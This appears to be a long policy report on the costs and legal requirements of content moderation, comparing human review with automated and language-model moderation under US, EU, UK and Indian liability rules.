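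The board wants platforms to let users give written reasons for an appeal, to disclose the role of automation and to prioritise human review of borderline cases. It also notes that Instagram has no temporary suspension for breaking content rules. The only step before a permanent ban is losing access to live broadcasting, so a wrong decision at the last stage is unusually harmful. Under the earlier escalation rule, if a wrongful ban costs a business $10,000, a 25-cent review is worthwhile even if it lowers the chance of error by only 0.0025 percentage points. Meta has less reason to pay for that review as long as the business bears the loss.

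### Errors during elections

Several prominent failures occurred in October 2026. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. A spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of activity. The next day he said that Meta's security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. According to these explanations, as Wallace reports them, the fault lay in systems that look for suspicious behaviour, so the episode provides little evidence of how well language models apply content rules. It does show that average error rates poorly reflect the timing of errors, since a 90-minute suspension on an ordinary day would have mattered far less.

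In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta blamed technical errors. Prosecutors replied that the errors differed between the candidates, which they thought undermined that explanation. But accidental errors can also affect one side more than the other, especially if there are only a few. To distinguish bias from chance, the court would need to know how many posts each campaign published, how many Meta restricted and how many of those restrictions were wrong.

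On October 15 the electoral court ordered equal treatment, with a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) for each day of non-compliance. Meta responded with a list of 17 measures, including having a person review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

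## How the cost of moderation changes with a platform's size

Meta can spread the cost of its moderation software over billions of posts, while a hobby forum may have only a few thousand. Fixed cost, which stays the same however many posts a platform has, therefore matters most for small platforms, whereas unit cost, the cost of moderating each post, matters more for large ones.

### The break-even volume

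Suppose a platform receives N posts a year and a human review costs h. If people review every post, the yearly cost is:

manual cost = N × h

Now suppose software judges every post at a price of m and sends a share r of them to reviewers. If the software also has a fixed cost of F a year, the total is:

automated cost = F + N × (m + r × h)

The two costs are equal when:

N = F ÷ (h − m − r × h)

The part in brackets is the saving per post. If a review costs 10 cents, a machine judgment costs 0.05 cents and reviewers see 2% of posts, the saving is 9.75 cents. Software with a fixed cost of $300,000 then pays for itself at about 3.1 million posts a year, and software with a fixed cost of $20,000 at about 205,000. The break-even volume is lower for video because human review costs more. At the prices in the Zefr study (65 cents for a reviewer and 1.8 cents for the cheapest Gemini model), the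 $300,000 system would break even at about 485,000 videos a year.

The price of a machine judgment hardly affects these results. Making these judgments free would lower the break-even volume by only 0.5%. Halving the fixed cost would halve the break-even volume, and sending half of all posts to human reviewers instead of 2% would roughly double it.

### What the fixed cost pays for

| Part of the fixed cost | What makes it grow |
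|---|---|
| Engineering | Kinds of post, such as text, images and live video |
| Policy writing | Rules |
| Labelled data for training | Rules and languages |
| Evaluation | Rules and languages |
| Appeals system | Kinds of penalty and legal requirements |
| Legal work | Countries |

Handling each appeal is a unit cost, but building the system that receives appeals is a fixed one.

A platform with ten rules in 24 languages has 240 combinations of rule and language to test. At the earlier price of $520 to $690 for checking 860 removals, measuring precision for every combination would cost about $125,000 to $166,000. This cost is the same whether the platform handles 100 million posts a year or 10 billion.

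A platform needs a written policy, legal advice and an appeals process even if it uses only human reviewers, so F in the break-even formula should include only the extra fixed cost of automation. Counting the whole compliance budget would make automation look like a worse investment than it is.

### Ofcom's wage and time assumptions

The most detailed public cost estimates are those Ofcom made in December 2024 for its first codes of practice. Ofcom started from median UK earnings in 2023 and added 22% for employers' other labour costs. It then doubled this to get a high estimate, mainly to allow for large US companies that pay more.

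| Occupation | Low annual cost | High annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | £60,305 | £120,609 |
| Content moderator | £38,430 | £76,860 |
| Other professionals, such as lawyers and product managers | £52,693 | £105,386 |

The moderator figure may be too high for some platforms, because the official job category also includes database administrators and many companies hire moderators in countries with lower pay. But several companies told Ofcom that its labour cost assumptions were too low. Google argued that such general assumptions couldn't produce reliable estimates for individual services.

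Ofcom used these wages to price three tasks that it recommends to large services and to smaller ones with several kinds of risk.

| Task | Work assumed for a small service | Small service | Large service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal content policy | Three weeks of professional time, four hours of senior management | £3,000–£7,000 | Tens of thousands of pounds or more |
| Set and track performance targets | 30 days of software engineering | £8,000–£16,000 | Tens or hundreds of thousands |
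| Decide which posts to review first | Three weeks of professional time, one day of senior management | £4,000–£7,000 | Tens of thousands |

Together these cost a small service £15,000 to £30,000, not including pay for people to review posts. Ofcom calculated the figures for its children's safety code and expects the costs for illegal content to be similar. It also assumes that maintaining any new software costs 25% of the original price each year.

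The cheap way to track performance is to estimate accuracy only from the outcomes of appeals, which can miss most mistakes. Rechecking a sample of decisions would be much more informative, but Ofcom acknowledges that it may add significant ongoing costs.

### Break-even with realistic prices

Ofcom's low estimate of a moderator's cost is £169 a day, or 21p to 28p per post for someone who handles 600 to 800 posts a day. The calculation below uses 25p for a moderator's decision and 1p for a language model's. The 1p figure is in the range that the ModerationBench results imply. The 2% escalation rate is an assumption because it depends on the threshold.

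Ofcom's estimate of the cost of building a hash-matching system is a reasonable stand-in for the fixed cost. It ranges from £17,000 for connecting to another company's service to £339,000 for a complex system. If the software lasts five years and annual maintenance costs 25% of the initial cost, the fixed cost is £7,650 to £152,550 a year.

| Posts per year | People review everything | Software, low fixed cost | Software, high fixed cost |
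|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £2,500 | £7,800 | £152,700 |
| 100,000 | £25,000 | £9,150 | £154,050 |
| 1 million | £250,000 | £22,650 | £167,550 |
| 100 million | £25 million | £1.51 million | £1.65 million |

The cheap system breaks even at about 33,000 posts a year (roughly 90 a day) and the expensive one at about 650,000 (roughly 1,800 a day). At 100 million posts, the choice of system changes the total cost by less than 10%. However large the platform gets, the cost per post can't fall below 1.5p unless the model becomes cheaper or reviewers see a smaller share of posts.

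These figures hold only if mistakes by software and by people cost the same per post. If the software made one extra mistake in every 200 posts and each cost £10, the saving would fall from 23.5p to 18.5p per post and the break-even volume would rise by 27%. If the extra mistakes cost more than 23.5p per post on average, software would be more expensive than people at any volume.

### Platforms that read only reported posts

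Many small platforms don't read every post, so they pay less than the manual cost in the table. If users report 1% of posts and a reviewer checks only those, the average cost is 0.25p per post, a quarter of the price of the language model. In that case, software that checks every post costs more at any volume.

A small platform would buy automated moderation software to find violations that nobody reports. The software may be well worth the money, but savings on wages would not cover the expense. Complying with a law that requires platforms to look for illegal posts therefore costs a small platform more than complying with a law that only requires it to answer complaints.

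Human review also has a fixed cost if a platform must respond quickly at any hour. Keeping one moderator on duty around the clock takes 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year. Ofcom assumes 228 working days per person, so this requires 4.8 people and costs about £185,000. This team could review more than 650,000 posts a year, but a platform that needed only 100,000 reviews would pay £1.85 per review. Software that acts on urgent cases overnight could save such a platform far more than the break-even formula implies.

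### Hash matching at three sizes

Ofcom modelled the cost of matching child sexual abuse images for three hypothetical services. The cost of building the system covers two to 18 months of a software engineer's time and the same amount of other professionals' time. The costs per user are calculated from Ofcom's totals.

| | File-sharing service, 70,000 UK users | High-risk service, 700,000 UK users | Medium-risk service, 7 million UK users |
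|---|---|---|---|
| Building the system | £17,000–£339,000 | £17,000–£339,000 | £17,000–£339,000 |
| Running it for a year | £8,000–£91,000 | £33,000–£150,000 | £118,000–£224,000 |
| Running cost per user | 11p–£1.30 | 5p–21p | 1.7p–3.2p |
| Cost over ten years | £73,000–£997,000 | £262,000–£1.43 million | £883,000–£1.97 million |
| Benefit over ten years | £527,000 | £2.83 million | £6.22 million |

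Ofcom thinks it very unlikely that the smallest service would have costs at the top of its range or that the largest would have costs at the bottom of its range. A fairer comparison is therefore 11p per user for the smallest and 3.2p for the largest. On that basis, the small service pays three to four times as much per user, which is a real disadvantage but much smaller than the gap between the extremes in the table.

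Ofcom assumed that fees and computing costs rise in proportion to users, which makes the gap narrower than if all technology costs were fixed. It put these costs at a minimum of £1,000 a year, rising to £1 million for a service that reaches the whole UK population. They account for roughly £100,000 of the annual running cost of the service with 7 million users.

The cost of human review depends more on a service's risk than on its size. Ofcom expects the high-risk service to make 311 UK reports of abuse material a year and to need 0.7 of a moderator, at a cost of £18,000 to £55,000. The figures for the medium-risk service leave about £10,000 to £40,000 for moderators, although that service has ten times as many users.

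The high-risk service would pay £58 to £177 per report, hundreds of times the 25p for an ordinary review, partly because a report can contain many images. Ofcom also based its staffing ratio on a company whose moderators spent time on false matches and on material unrelated to the UK, so the cost of a UK report alone is lower. Still, a single average price for human review doesn't fit illegal material that someone has to document for the police. Ofcom wrote to six companies to check its staffing estimates. Only two replied, but their costs were broadly consistent with its model.

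The benefits in the table include only the prevention of physical sexual abuse. For the service with 700,000 users, Ofcom expects matching to protect about three children a year, a benefit of £314,000 at a Home Office estimate of nearly £108,000 per victim. This exceeds the running cost even at the top of the range. But the platform pays for matching, while the benefit goes to children and the public, so a platform that considers only its own profits may still decide against it.

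Ofcom initially proposed exempting file-sharing services with fewer than 70,000 users. It dropped this threshold because some very small services host large amounts of abuse material and offenders could move to exempt ones. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, extends hash matching to more services and to terrorist content, and recommends that some services use software to detect new abuse images. These measures still have to go through Parliament. A platform that already matches images can reuse much of its system for another database, but detecting new images requires separate testing and gives reviewers many more uncertain cases.

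### What platforms say they spend

An older survey found a much larger gap between small and large platforms. EY's *Understanding how platforms with video-sharing capabilities protect users from harmful content online* (2021), which the UK government commissioned, reported that small platforms (fewer than 100,000 users worldwide) spent more than £45 per user on safety each year, while large ones (more than 10 million) spent 25p to 50p.

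The £45 figure is a poor guide to what a typical small platform has to pay. EY surveyed only 12 platforms of all sizes, and some of the small ones may have been loss-making start-ups spending ahead of growth. The totals also included age checks, parental controls and other measures besides moderation. Some very small platforms spent only hundreds of pounds a year in total.

The survey helps explain why larger platforms have a cost advantage. They often built their own software, which is mostly a fixed cost, while smaller platforms tended to buy it from suppliers that charged per check. These suppliers gave big customers substantial discounts, which also lowered large platforms' unit costs. Small platforms spent 21% of their safety budgets on outside suppliers, compared with 7% to 12% at medium and large platforms.

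Moderation costs some businesses very little. In *organisations approaches to preventing harm online*, a study on the UK government's website, a retail site with 10 to 49 employees estimated that moderating its customer reviews cost £50 a month. At Ofcom's lower hourly rate of £20, that pays for two and a half hours of a moderator's time a month. Even the cheapest automated system in the earlier calculation would cost more than ten times as much. In the same study, a forum whose whole business was users' posts spent 7% of its total budget on moderation.

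### Sharing the fixed cost

Small platforms can avoid much of the fixed cost by using tools built by others. For known abuse images, Ofcom found that membership of the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity, starts at £1,000 a year and includes a hash list and matching technology such as PhotoDNA. The fee depends on the company's size and industry. The US non-profit Thorn also bases its prices partly on company size and the number of checks. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection works with smaller providers to offer low-cost options.

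Shared databases can also set the legal standard. In its *Statement* (May 2026) on intimate images, Ofcom aims for platforms to use a database at least as good as StopNCII.org's. A small platform can join that scheme, while one that builds its own database has to show that it is just as good. However, one platform told EY in 2021 that some lists of abuse material could be prohibitively expensive for small companies outside the United States.

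Platforms can also rent administrative software. Ofcom found systems for tracking moderation performance from about £50 a month per staff user. At that price, a team of two would pay about £1,200 a year, less than the £2,000 needed just to maintain the cheapest custom system.

Providers of hosted language models charge by usage, so at 1p per post, a forum with 10,000 posts a year would pay about £100 a year. The forum would still need someone to connect the model, write the prompt and check the results on its own posts. That work could easily cost more than several years of model use.

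Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no charge per post but need a powerful computer. If renting a machine for Gemma 4 costs $2 an hour, or $48 a day, that comes to about 0.07 cents per post at the earlier rate of 70,000 posts a day. For a forum with 1,000 posts a day, it comes to 4.8 cents per post, nearly five times the price of a hosted model at one cent. The forum would need 4,800 posts a day to match the hosted model's price. It could run the machine for only half an hour each night, but harmful posts would stay up until then.

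The cheapest model can perform poorly, as Llama Guard 4 did on Bluesky posts. To find out how well a free model applies the platform's rules, a platform has to pay for a test on labelled data.

Open-source forum software such as Discourse includes a queue where moderators can review reported posts, so a small community does not have to build one. Someone still has to install updates and keep the site running.

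### The end of Perspective API

A platform that uses another company's moderation tool depends on that company to keep running it. Perspective API, Google's free toxicity classifier, will shut down on 31 December 2026. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Google won't offer direct help with moving to another service. Google stopped handling requests for access and higher usage limits after February, so a growing forum could reach its limit months before the shutdown.

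Perspective was too inaccurate to delete posts on its own, but its closure removes a free and useful way to decide which posts reviewers should read first.

Discourse offered Perspective as a plugin. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, one forum owner wrote that they had no other toxicity tool. Others recommended using a language model with Discourse's automation features. If a model cost one cent per post, a forum with a million posts a year would pay $10,000 a year to replace Perspective, which was free.

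The forum would also have to choose new thresholds, because a score of 0.8 from one model doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another. Labelling 1,000 posts to set them, with three reviews each, would cost $600 to $800 at the US wages given earlier. Two weeks of a software engineer's time would add about £2,400 at Ofcom's low rate. A forum that had kept a labelled set of its own posts could reuse it to test possible replacements, now and after any later closure.

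*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure of Perspective as a loss of shared measurement infrastructure for researchers. If a study has used Perspective to track toxicity on a platform for several years, a change of classifier could look like a change in users' behaviour. The researchers would need to score the same posts with both tools before Perspective closes.

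Hosted language models carry the same risk, since their owners can change the price, replace the model or withdraw it. A platform that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the same version, but must pay for hardware and maintenance staff.

### Volunteer moderators

Volunteers cost a platform almost nothing in wages, so estimates of moderation costs rarely include their work. If a forum has ten volunteers who each moderate for five hours a week, they work 2,600 hours a year, worth £52,000 at Ofcom's £20 an hour. That is more than the yearly cost of a full-time moderator, but the forum's accounts would show no spending on reviewers.

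When volunteers review posts for free, h in the break-even formula is zero, so no number of posts would justify paying for software. Relying on this result can lead a forum to waste a lot of its volunteers' time. If a £7,800 system saved half of their 2,600 hours, each hour saved would cost £6, well below the value of the work. Some volunteer communities, including some on Reddit, save time by using bots to apply simple rules.

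Volunteers often know the community's language and habits better than contractors do, but the platform can't require them to work nights or look at violent material. They can also leave at any time. If the ten volunteers quit, the forum would have to pay £52,000 a year for the same number of hours, even though it had gained no users.

Ofcom asks large services, and those with several kinds of risk, to train their paid moderators but only to give volunteers access to suitable materials. This keeps compliance costs down for community-run sites, but it also means that the people who make most of the decisions there may have had no training in recognising illegal content.

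## What liability rules require of a moderation system

A forum that reads only the posts its users report can comply with some laws on user content but not others. Some laws leave moderation to the platform, while others require it to answer complaints, meet a deadline or look for illegal posts itself. A platform usually needs software to search for illegal posts or meet very short deadlines, and it needs people to comply with rules on complaints.

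| What the law demands | Example | Can reviewers do it alone? | Can software do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, for most posts | US Section 230 | Yes | Yes |
| Action after a notice | EU Digital Services Act | Yes, if there are few notices | Only the first decision, not complaints |
| Removal within an hour of an official order | EU terrorist content regulation | Yes, with someone always on call | In principle |
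| Removal of a reported intimate image and its copies within 48 hours | US Take It Down Act | Only on a small site | Yes, but with more wrongful removals |
| Detection of known illegal images | UK Online Safety Act codes | No | No, people must check some matches |
| Blocking of copyright works | Article 17 of the EU copyright directive | Not on a large platform | No, people must review disputes |

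### Immunity in the United States

Section 230, a US law from 1996, stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. It also protects platforms that remove material they consider objectionable, if they act in good faith. A platform is therefore rarely liable for a missed violation or a wrongful removal, whether it uses reviewers, software or neither.

The immunity doesn't cover federal crimes, intellectual property or, since 2018, certain sex trafficking claims. Courts disagree about whether it covers recommendations. In 2024 a federal appeals court let a mother sue TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had tried a "blackout challenge" that the app recommended. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. Another appeals court took the opposite view in a case against Facebook in 2025. If the first court is right, a platform can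 be liable for how its software ranks posts even when it isn't liable for hosting them.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a platform from copyright liability if it removes material promptly after a valid notice. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the platform must then restore the material 10 to 14 business days later unless the claimant sues. Software can check whether a notice contains the required information, and a small site can do this by hand.

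The federal law on reporting child sexual abuse material explicitly does not require platforms to search for it. Platforms with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $1 million for repeatedly and deliberately failing to report it.

### Liability after a notice in the EU

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform isn't liable for an illegal post if it doesn't know about the post, or if it acts quickly once it does. A notice counts as knowledge only if a careful platform could see that the post was illegal without a detailed legal examination. A report of an explicit death threat would usually meet this test, but a restaurant owner's complaint that a bad review is false often wouldn't.

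The DSA sets no deadline in hours for handling notices. Platforms must decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective" way, and may use software if they tell the person who sent the notice. A team of reviewers can therefore comply without software if it can keep up with the notices.

Article 8 bars authorities from imposing a general duty to monitor posts or look for illegal activity, but they can still require narrower searches. In a 2019 case about insults to an Austrian politician, the EU's Court of Justice held that a court could order Facebook to remove identical posts and ones with essentially the same message. Any differences from the original had to be small enough that Facebook could find the posts with automated tools, without judging each one afresh.

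In a case decided in December 2025, someone had posted a false advertisement for a woman's sexual services on a Romanian online marketplace, with her photos and phone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but the Court of Justice held that data protection law required the operator to identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, and to check that the advertiser was the person described. The operator couldn't use its immunity as a host to avoid these duties. If courts apply the same reasoning to social media, waiting for notices won't be enough for posts about people's health, religion or sex lives.

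Platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content. This can push them to use automated detection even though they have no general duty to monitor content.

### Turning a deadline into shifts

The table shows how many notices would pass their deadline unopened if a team worked only from nine to five. These figures hold if notices arrive evenly through the week and the team clears the backlog as soon as it starts work.

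| Rule | Deadline | Missed by a team working Monday to Friday | Missed by a team working every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU orders to remove terrorist content | 1 hour | 73% | 63% |
| Complaints about intimate images in India | 2 hours | 70% | 58% |
| Court and government orders in India | 3 hours | 67% | 54% |
| Removal notices from Australia's online safety regulator | 24 hours | 24% | 0% |
| Reports of intimate images in the US and UK | 48 hours | 10% | 0% |

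One extra shift each weekend is enough to meet the 48-hour deadline in this example. At Ofcom's low estimate of a moderator's cost, these shifts cost about £9,000 a year, while continuous cover costs £185,000. With a deadline of three hours or less, a platform needs night staff, someone on call or software that can act on its own.

Amendments to India's rules that took effect on 20 February 2026 cut the time for complying with court and government orders from 36 hours to three, and the time for acting on complaints about intimate images from 24 hours to two. Platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India must also appoint someone to deal with law enforcement around the clock.

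A deadline also determines how many people a platform needs when notices surge. Suppose 5,000 notices arrive at once after an attack and each takes 30 seconds to review. If reviewers are productive for three-quarters of their shift, a three-hour deadline requires 19 people on duty at a time, while a 48-hour deadline requires two. Facebook takes a median of 9.2 hours to handle EU notices, which is well within 48 hours but would miss India's limits in more than half of cases.

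The EU's one-hour rule is easier to meet than it looks because a national authority decides that a post is terrorist content before ordering its removal. The platform only has to check that the order is genuine and remove the post, which an on-call employee can do. Except in emergencies, the authority must explain the procedure at least 12 hours before sending a platform its first order.

Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The platform has to judge whether the request is valid. A valid request includes a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a statement that the person didn't consent. A reviewer can check that all of these are present but usually can't tell whether the statement is true.

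The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A reviewer on a small forum may be able to find them by hand, but a large platform needs hash matching.

A platform could meet the 48-hour deadline by automatically removing every image that someone reports in the correct form. The Act protects good-faith removals even if the image turns out to be lawful, and gives the uploader no right to a counter-notice. It therefore gives a platform little legal reason to pay a person to catch false requests.

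### The UK's 48-hour rule

The UK created a similar duty in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April. While the bill was before Parliament, the government said the duty would cover the reported image and any content that was "substantially the same". This is broader than the US rule on identical copies, so exact hashes wouldn't be enough. A platform would need perceptual hashes, or reviewers who could recognise a cropped version.

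The Act also makes it a crime to disobey certain Ofcom orders about intimate images, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). Executives who fail to remove an image after such an order without a reasonable excuse could personally face prison or a fine, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The government can create a register of intimate images that platforms must block, and set penalties of up to £3 million.

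The 48-hour duty may not apply to platforms yet. Several sections in the same part of the Act had no start date in the official text, and Ofcom said in September that it would consult by the end of 2026 on changing its codes to reflect the new rule.

### Duties to look for illegal content

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take proportionate steps against illegal content, and Ofcom's codes of practice recommend specific steps. The codes aren't mandatory, but according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a platform that follows all the relevant measures counts as complying with the law, and one that takes other steps must record them and explain how they meet the same duty.

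On 18 May 2026, Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) announced that the codes would recommend hash matching against intimate images that people share without consent. The measure took effect on 30 September, the date given in Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*. The draft put before Parliament, Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), applies it to services where users can share images and that fall into one of these groups:

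- Services at high risk of intimate image abuse that have more than 700,000 monthly UK users.
- Pornography services and file-sharing or file-storage services at high risk, whatever their size.
- Services at medium or high risk with more than 7 million monthly UK users, which is Ofcom's definition of a large service.

The measure covers a high-risk file-sharing site with 5,000 UK users but not a high-risk photo forum with 500,000. It applies only to content that users share publicly. Covered services should scan the images they already hold as well as new uploads.

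Hash matching requires both software and human reviewers. Reviewers need the software because a hash doesn't show them what the original image looked like. When an upload matches an unverified hash for the first time, the platform should review the image before deciding whether to remove it. If the software has proved reliable, the platform can remove later matches automatically, but people should still check "an appropriate proportion" of them. Ofcom sets no percentage, and the proportion depends on the software's performance and the harm that a wrong decision could do.

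The rules for correcting the database are more precise. Suppose a platform finds that an upload matched to an unverified hash is an ordinary holiday photo. If the two hashes are identical, the platform should try to have the hash removed from the database. If they are only similar, the hash in the database may belong to a different image that is abusive, so the false match isn't enough reason to remove it. The platform should also review its balance between precision and recall at least every six months, and keep a written record of how it chose that balance.

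### Detecting abuse images that nobody has identified

Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), the decision of 16 November on new child sexual abuse images, is more demanding because certain services would need a classifier or something similar to find such images. It also recommends that platforms ban users who share child sexual abuse content and keep illegal posts out of children's recommended feeds.

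None of this was in force in early December 2026. Either House has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom then issues them, according to the minister's statement to Parliament, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026). They therefore can't start before mid-January 2027, and Parliament's Christmas break may delay them further. The intimate image measure took about four months to take effect after it was presented to Parliament on 1 June. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists a separate new code for detecting unknown content, alongside amendments to four existing codes. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using such detection software against a wider range of harms.

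Section 121 of the Online Safety Act also gives Ofcom a stronger power, which it can't use yet, to order a platform to use accredited technology against terrorist or child abuse content. According to Ofcom's implementation plan (2023, last updated in July 2026), the government must first approve minimum standards of accuracy, and the technology must then be tested and accredited. Such an order would leave the platform much less choice than a code does.

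Since 7 April 2026, platforms where users share content have also had to report any child sexual exploitation and abuse content they detect to the UK's National Crime Agency, unless it has already been reported. Foreign platforms have to report only content linked to the UK. Better detection will therefore create more reporting work.

### Copyright filters in the EU

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes platforms that host large amounts of users' music, video and other works directly liable for infringing uploads. To avoid liability, a platform must make "best efforts" to get a licence and to block specific works that rights holders have identified. It must also remove a work after a proper notice and try to stop people uploading it again.

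On a large platform, only matching software can do this. But the directive also protects quotation, criticism and parody, which matching software can't reliably recognise. In 2022 the Court of Justice rejected Poland's challenge to these rules but ruled out filters that can't adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. It also held that platforms can't be required to block uploads whose legality they would have to assess independently.

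Germany's version of the rules sets limits that software can check. An upload can stay online while a dispute is pending if it uses less than half of a work, combines the extract with other material and takes no more than 15 seconds of film or music, or 160 characters of text. Users can also mark longer extracts as lawful. The limits are crude, since a clip's length doesn't determine whether it is fair criticism, but they leave fewer cases for people to judge straight away.

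The directive requires human review of disputed decisions to block or remove uploads, so platforms can't fully automate moderation even when their matching software is accurate.

### Where the law requires a person

Article 20 of the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions solely by automated means. Users have at least six months to complain.

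The rule doesn't apply to the first decision, so a platform can remove millions of posts without human review and involve people only when someone objects. Facebook received roughly 2.25 million EU complaints against removals in the first half of 2025, or about 12,400 a day. Handling them would take about 17 reviewers on duty each day at 30 seconds per complaint, or about 173 at five minutes per complaint.

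The DSA doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on each complaint or whether they must see the post before the software's decision. A reviewer who simply defers to the software could arguably satisfy the wording. Regulators could test for this by asking platforms how often reviewers disagree with the software and how long they spend on each complaint.

Other laws put people at different points in the process:

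- The EU's terrorist content regulation requires human oversight and verification when a platform uses software to meet a duty to take specific measures against terrorist content. It doesn't let authorities require automated tools.
- India requires platforms with more than 5 million registered users there to have people oversee the software they use to detect certain kinds of illegal content.
- The EU's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, which could include the loss of a business account.

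The DSA requires a statement of reasons, which software can fill in without a person. The statement has to cover the facts the platform relied on, the law or rule the post broke and how to challenge the decision, so a classifier score alone isn't enough. The duty to give reasons applies even to the smallest hosting firms, but not to deceptive, high-volume commercial content such as spam.

### Size thresholds and maximum penalties

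| Law | Size thresholds and exemptions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US Section 230 | None | None |
| US copyright notice rules | None | Damages of $150,000 per work for wilful infringement |
| US Take It Down Act | No size exemption, but excludes email, internet access and sites that mainly publish their own material | About $53,000 per violation |
| EU Digital Services Act | Small firms exempt from the complaints system and yearly reports; extra duties from 45 million monthly EU users | 6% of worldwide turnover |
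| EU terrorist content regulation | No size exemption | 4% of worldwide turnover for persistently missing the one-hour deadline |
| EU copyright directive, Article 17 | Lighter duties for services less than three years old with turnover below €10 million | Set by national law |
| UK Online Safety Act | No general size exemption; many recommended measures depend on risk and number of users | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
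| India's intermediary rules | Extra duties above 5 million registered users in India | Loss of immunity for users' posts |

The DSA's exemption for small firms covers those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. These firms must still accept notices of illegal content and give reasons for removals. Once a new service with lighter copyright duties passes 5 million monthly visitors, it must also stop people from re-uploading works after a notice.

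The percentages are maximum fines for failures by the company. Missing one hateful post wouldn't normally breach the DSA or the Online Safety Act, which mostly regulate a platform's systems. But the Take It Down Act's penalty can apply to each violation, so 100 ignored requests could in theory cost a platform $5.3 million.

### Penalties for removing too much

Of these laws, the DSA protects users most strongly against wrongful removal. Platforms must apply their own rules objectively and with regard to users' rights, explain their decisions and reverse them if a complaint is justified. They can be fined for breaching any of these duties, and users can seek compensation for losses that a breach causes. A platform isn't automatically fined for a mistaken removal, but it could be fined for ignoring users' complaints.

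EU copyright law also protects lawful uploads, though the consequences of breaking that rule depend on national law. Under US copyright law, a platform that ignores a valid counter-notice can lose its protection against the uploader's claims. Section 230 and the Take It Down Act instead protect platforms that remove content in good faith. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 to restrict removals by large platforms. In 2024 the US Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts and indicated that the Constitution generally protects a platform's choices about what appears in its feeds.

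The UK requires platforms to consider freedom of expression and let users complain about removals. The biggest services will also have specific duties to protect journalism, news publishers' content and content of democratic importance. Ofcom published its register of these services in July 2026 and consulted on the duties until the end of September, but its final decisions may not come until mid-2027. Until then, British rules on finding and removing illegal content will be much more detailed than those on leaving lawful content up.

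## Which firms can comply

Several of these laws exempt small firms from some duties, but the exemptions don't help a firm that can't afford to defend a lawsuit. A central question in the United States dispute over Section 230 is whether liability drives out small platforms and so protects the largest ones.

### The arguments for and against immunity

Strict liability makes a platform pay for harm however careful it was. The usual objection is that it favours large firms, because they can spread the fixed cost of automated moderation over more posts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a broader version of this argument in January 2022, emphasising lawyers and investors more than software. It argues that investors will avoid a start-up that might have to pay for anything its users write, and that a small firm can run out of money fighting claims it would eventually win. It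 quotes Mark Weinstein, head of the social network MeWe, who wrote that Facebook, Twitter and Google, unlike him, could hire the moderators and lawyers they would need without Section 230.

Cato also fears the return of the "moderator's dilemma". Before 1996, US courts were more likely to hold a platform liable for users' posts if it moderated them. Without Section 230, Cato argues, platforms would have to either check every post or stop moderating.

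Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that economics no longer supports broad immunity. In the 1990s it seemed impractical to ask platforms to police their users, but software can now screen participants and detect harm. Facebook, for example, disables more than a billion accounts a year, mostly automatically. Spier and Van Loo don't think market pressure is enough, because many victims don't use the platform and the platform can make money from harmful posts.

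The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Spier and Van Loo would hold most platforms liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, and would consider strict liability for extreme cases such as child pornography. They also think the early court decisions were wrong to focus on whether a platform had moderated in the past, because this rewarded platforms for doing nothing. They would ask instead whether the platform could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. This test would largely remove the dilemma, but a start-up would still need a lawyer to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

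Their reply on small firms is weaker. They cite a study of hazardous US industries between 1967 and 1980, which found that rising liability risk increased the number of small corporations by about 20%. But large companies may have left the dangerous work to small firms that had little money for victims to claim. In that case the new firms were a way to avoid liability, and the increase is weak evidence that small platforms could comply.

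A platform would have needed little automation to address Spier and Van Loo's main example of harmful content. A production company called GirlsDoPorn tricked women into making sex videos and posted them on Pornhub. Many victims told Pornhub about the deception and asked it to remove the videos, but it left them up. One employee reading the requests could have acted on them. The case is a good argument for making platforms liable after they receive a notice, which is also the kind of liability small firms can most easily handle.

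### Prices, investment, entry and over-removal

In *The economics of platform liability*, Lefouili and Madio (2022) trace the effects of stricter liability. They build no mathematical model of their own, and assume that lawmakers act first, platforms adjust and users then respond. They say there is too little empirical evidence to test many of these effects.

A platform may raise prices to pass on part of its costs. A marketplace that has to check its sellers may charge them more, so some leave, and buyers follow because there is less to buy. The marketplace could limit the loss of buyers by giving them a discount. A free social network may instead show users more advertisements or collect more of their data. Users could still be better off if they dislike illegal content more than advertisements.

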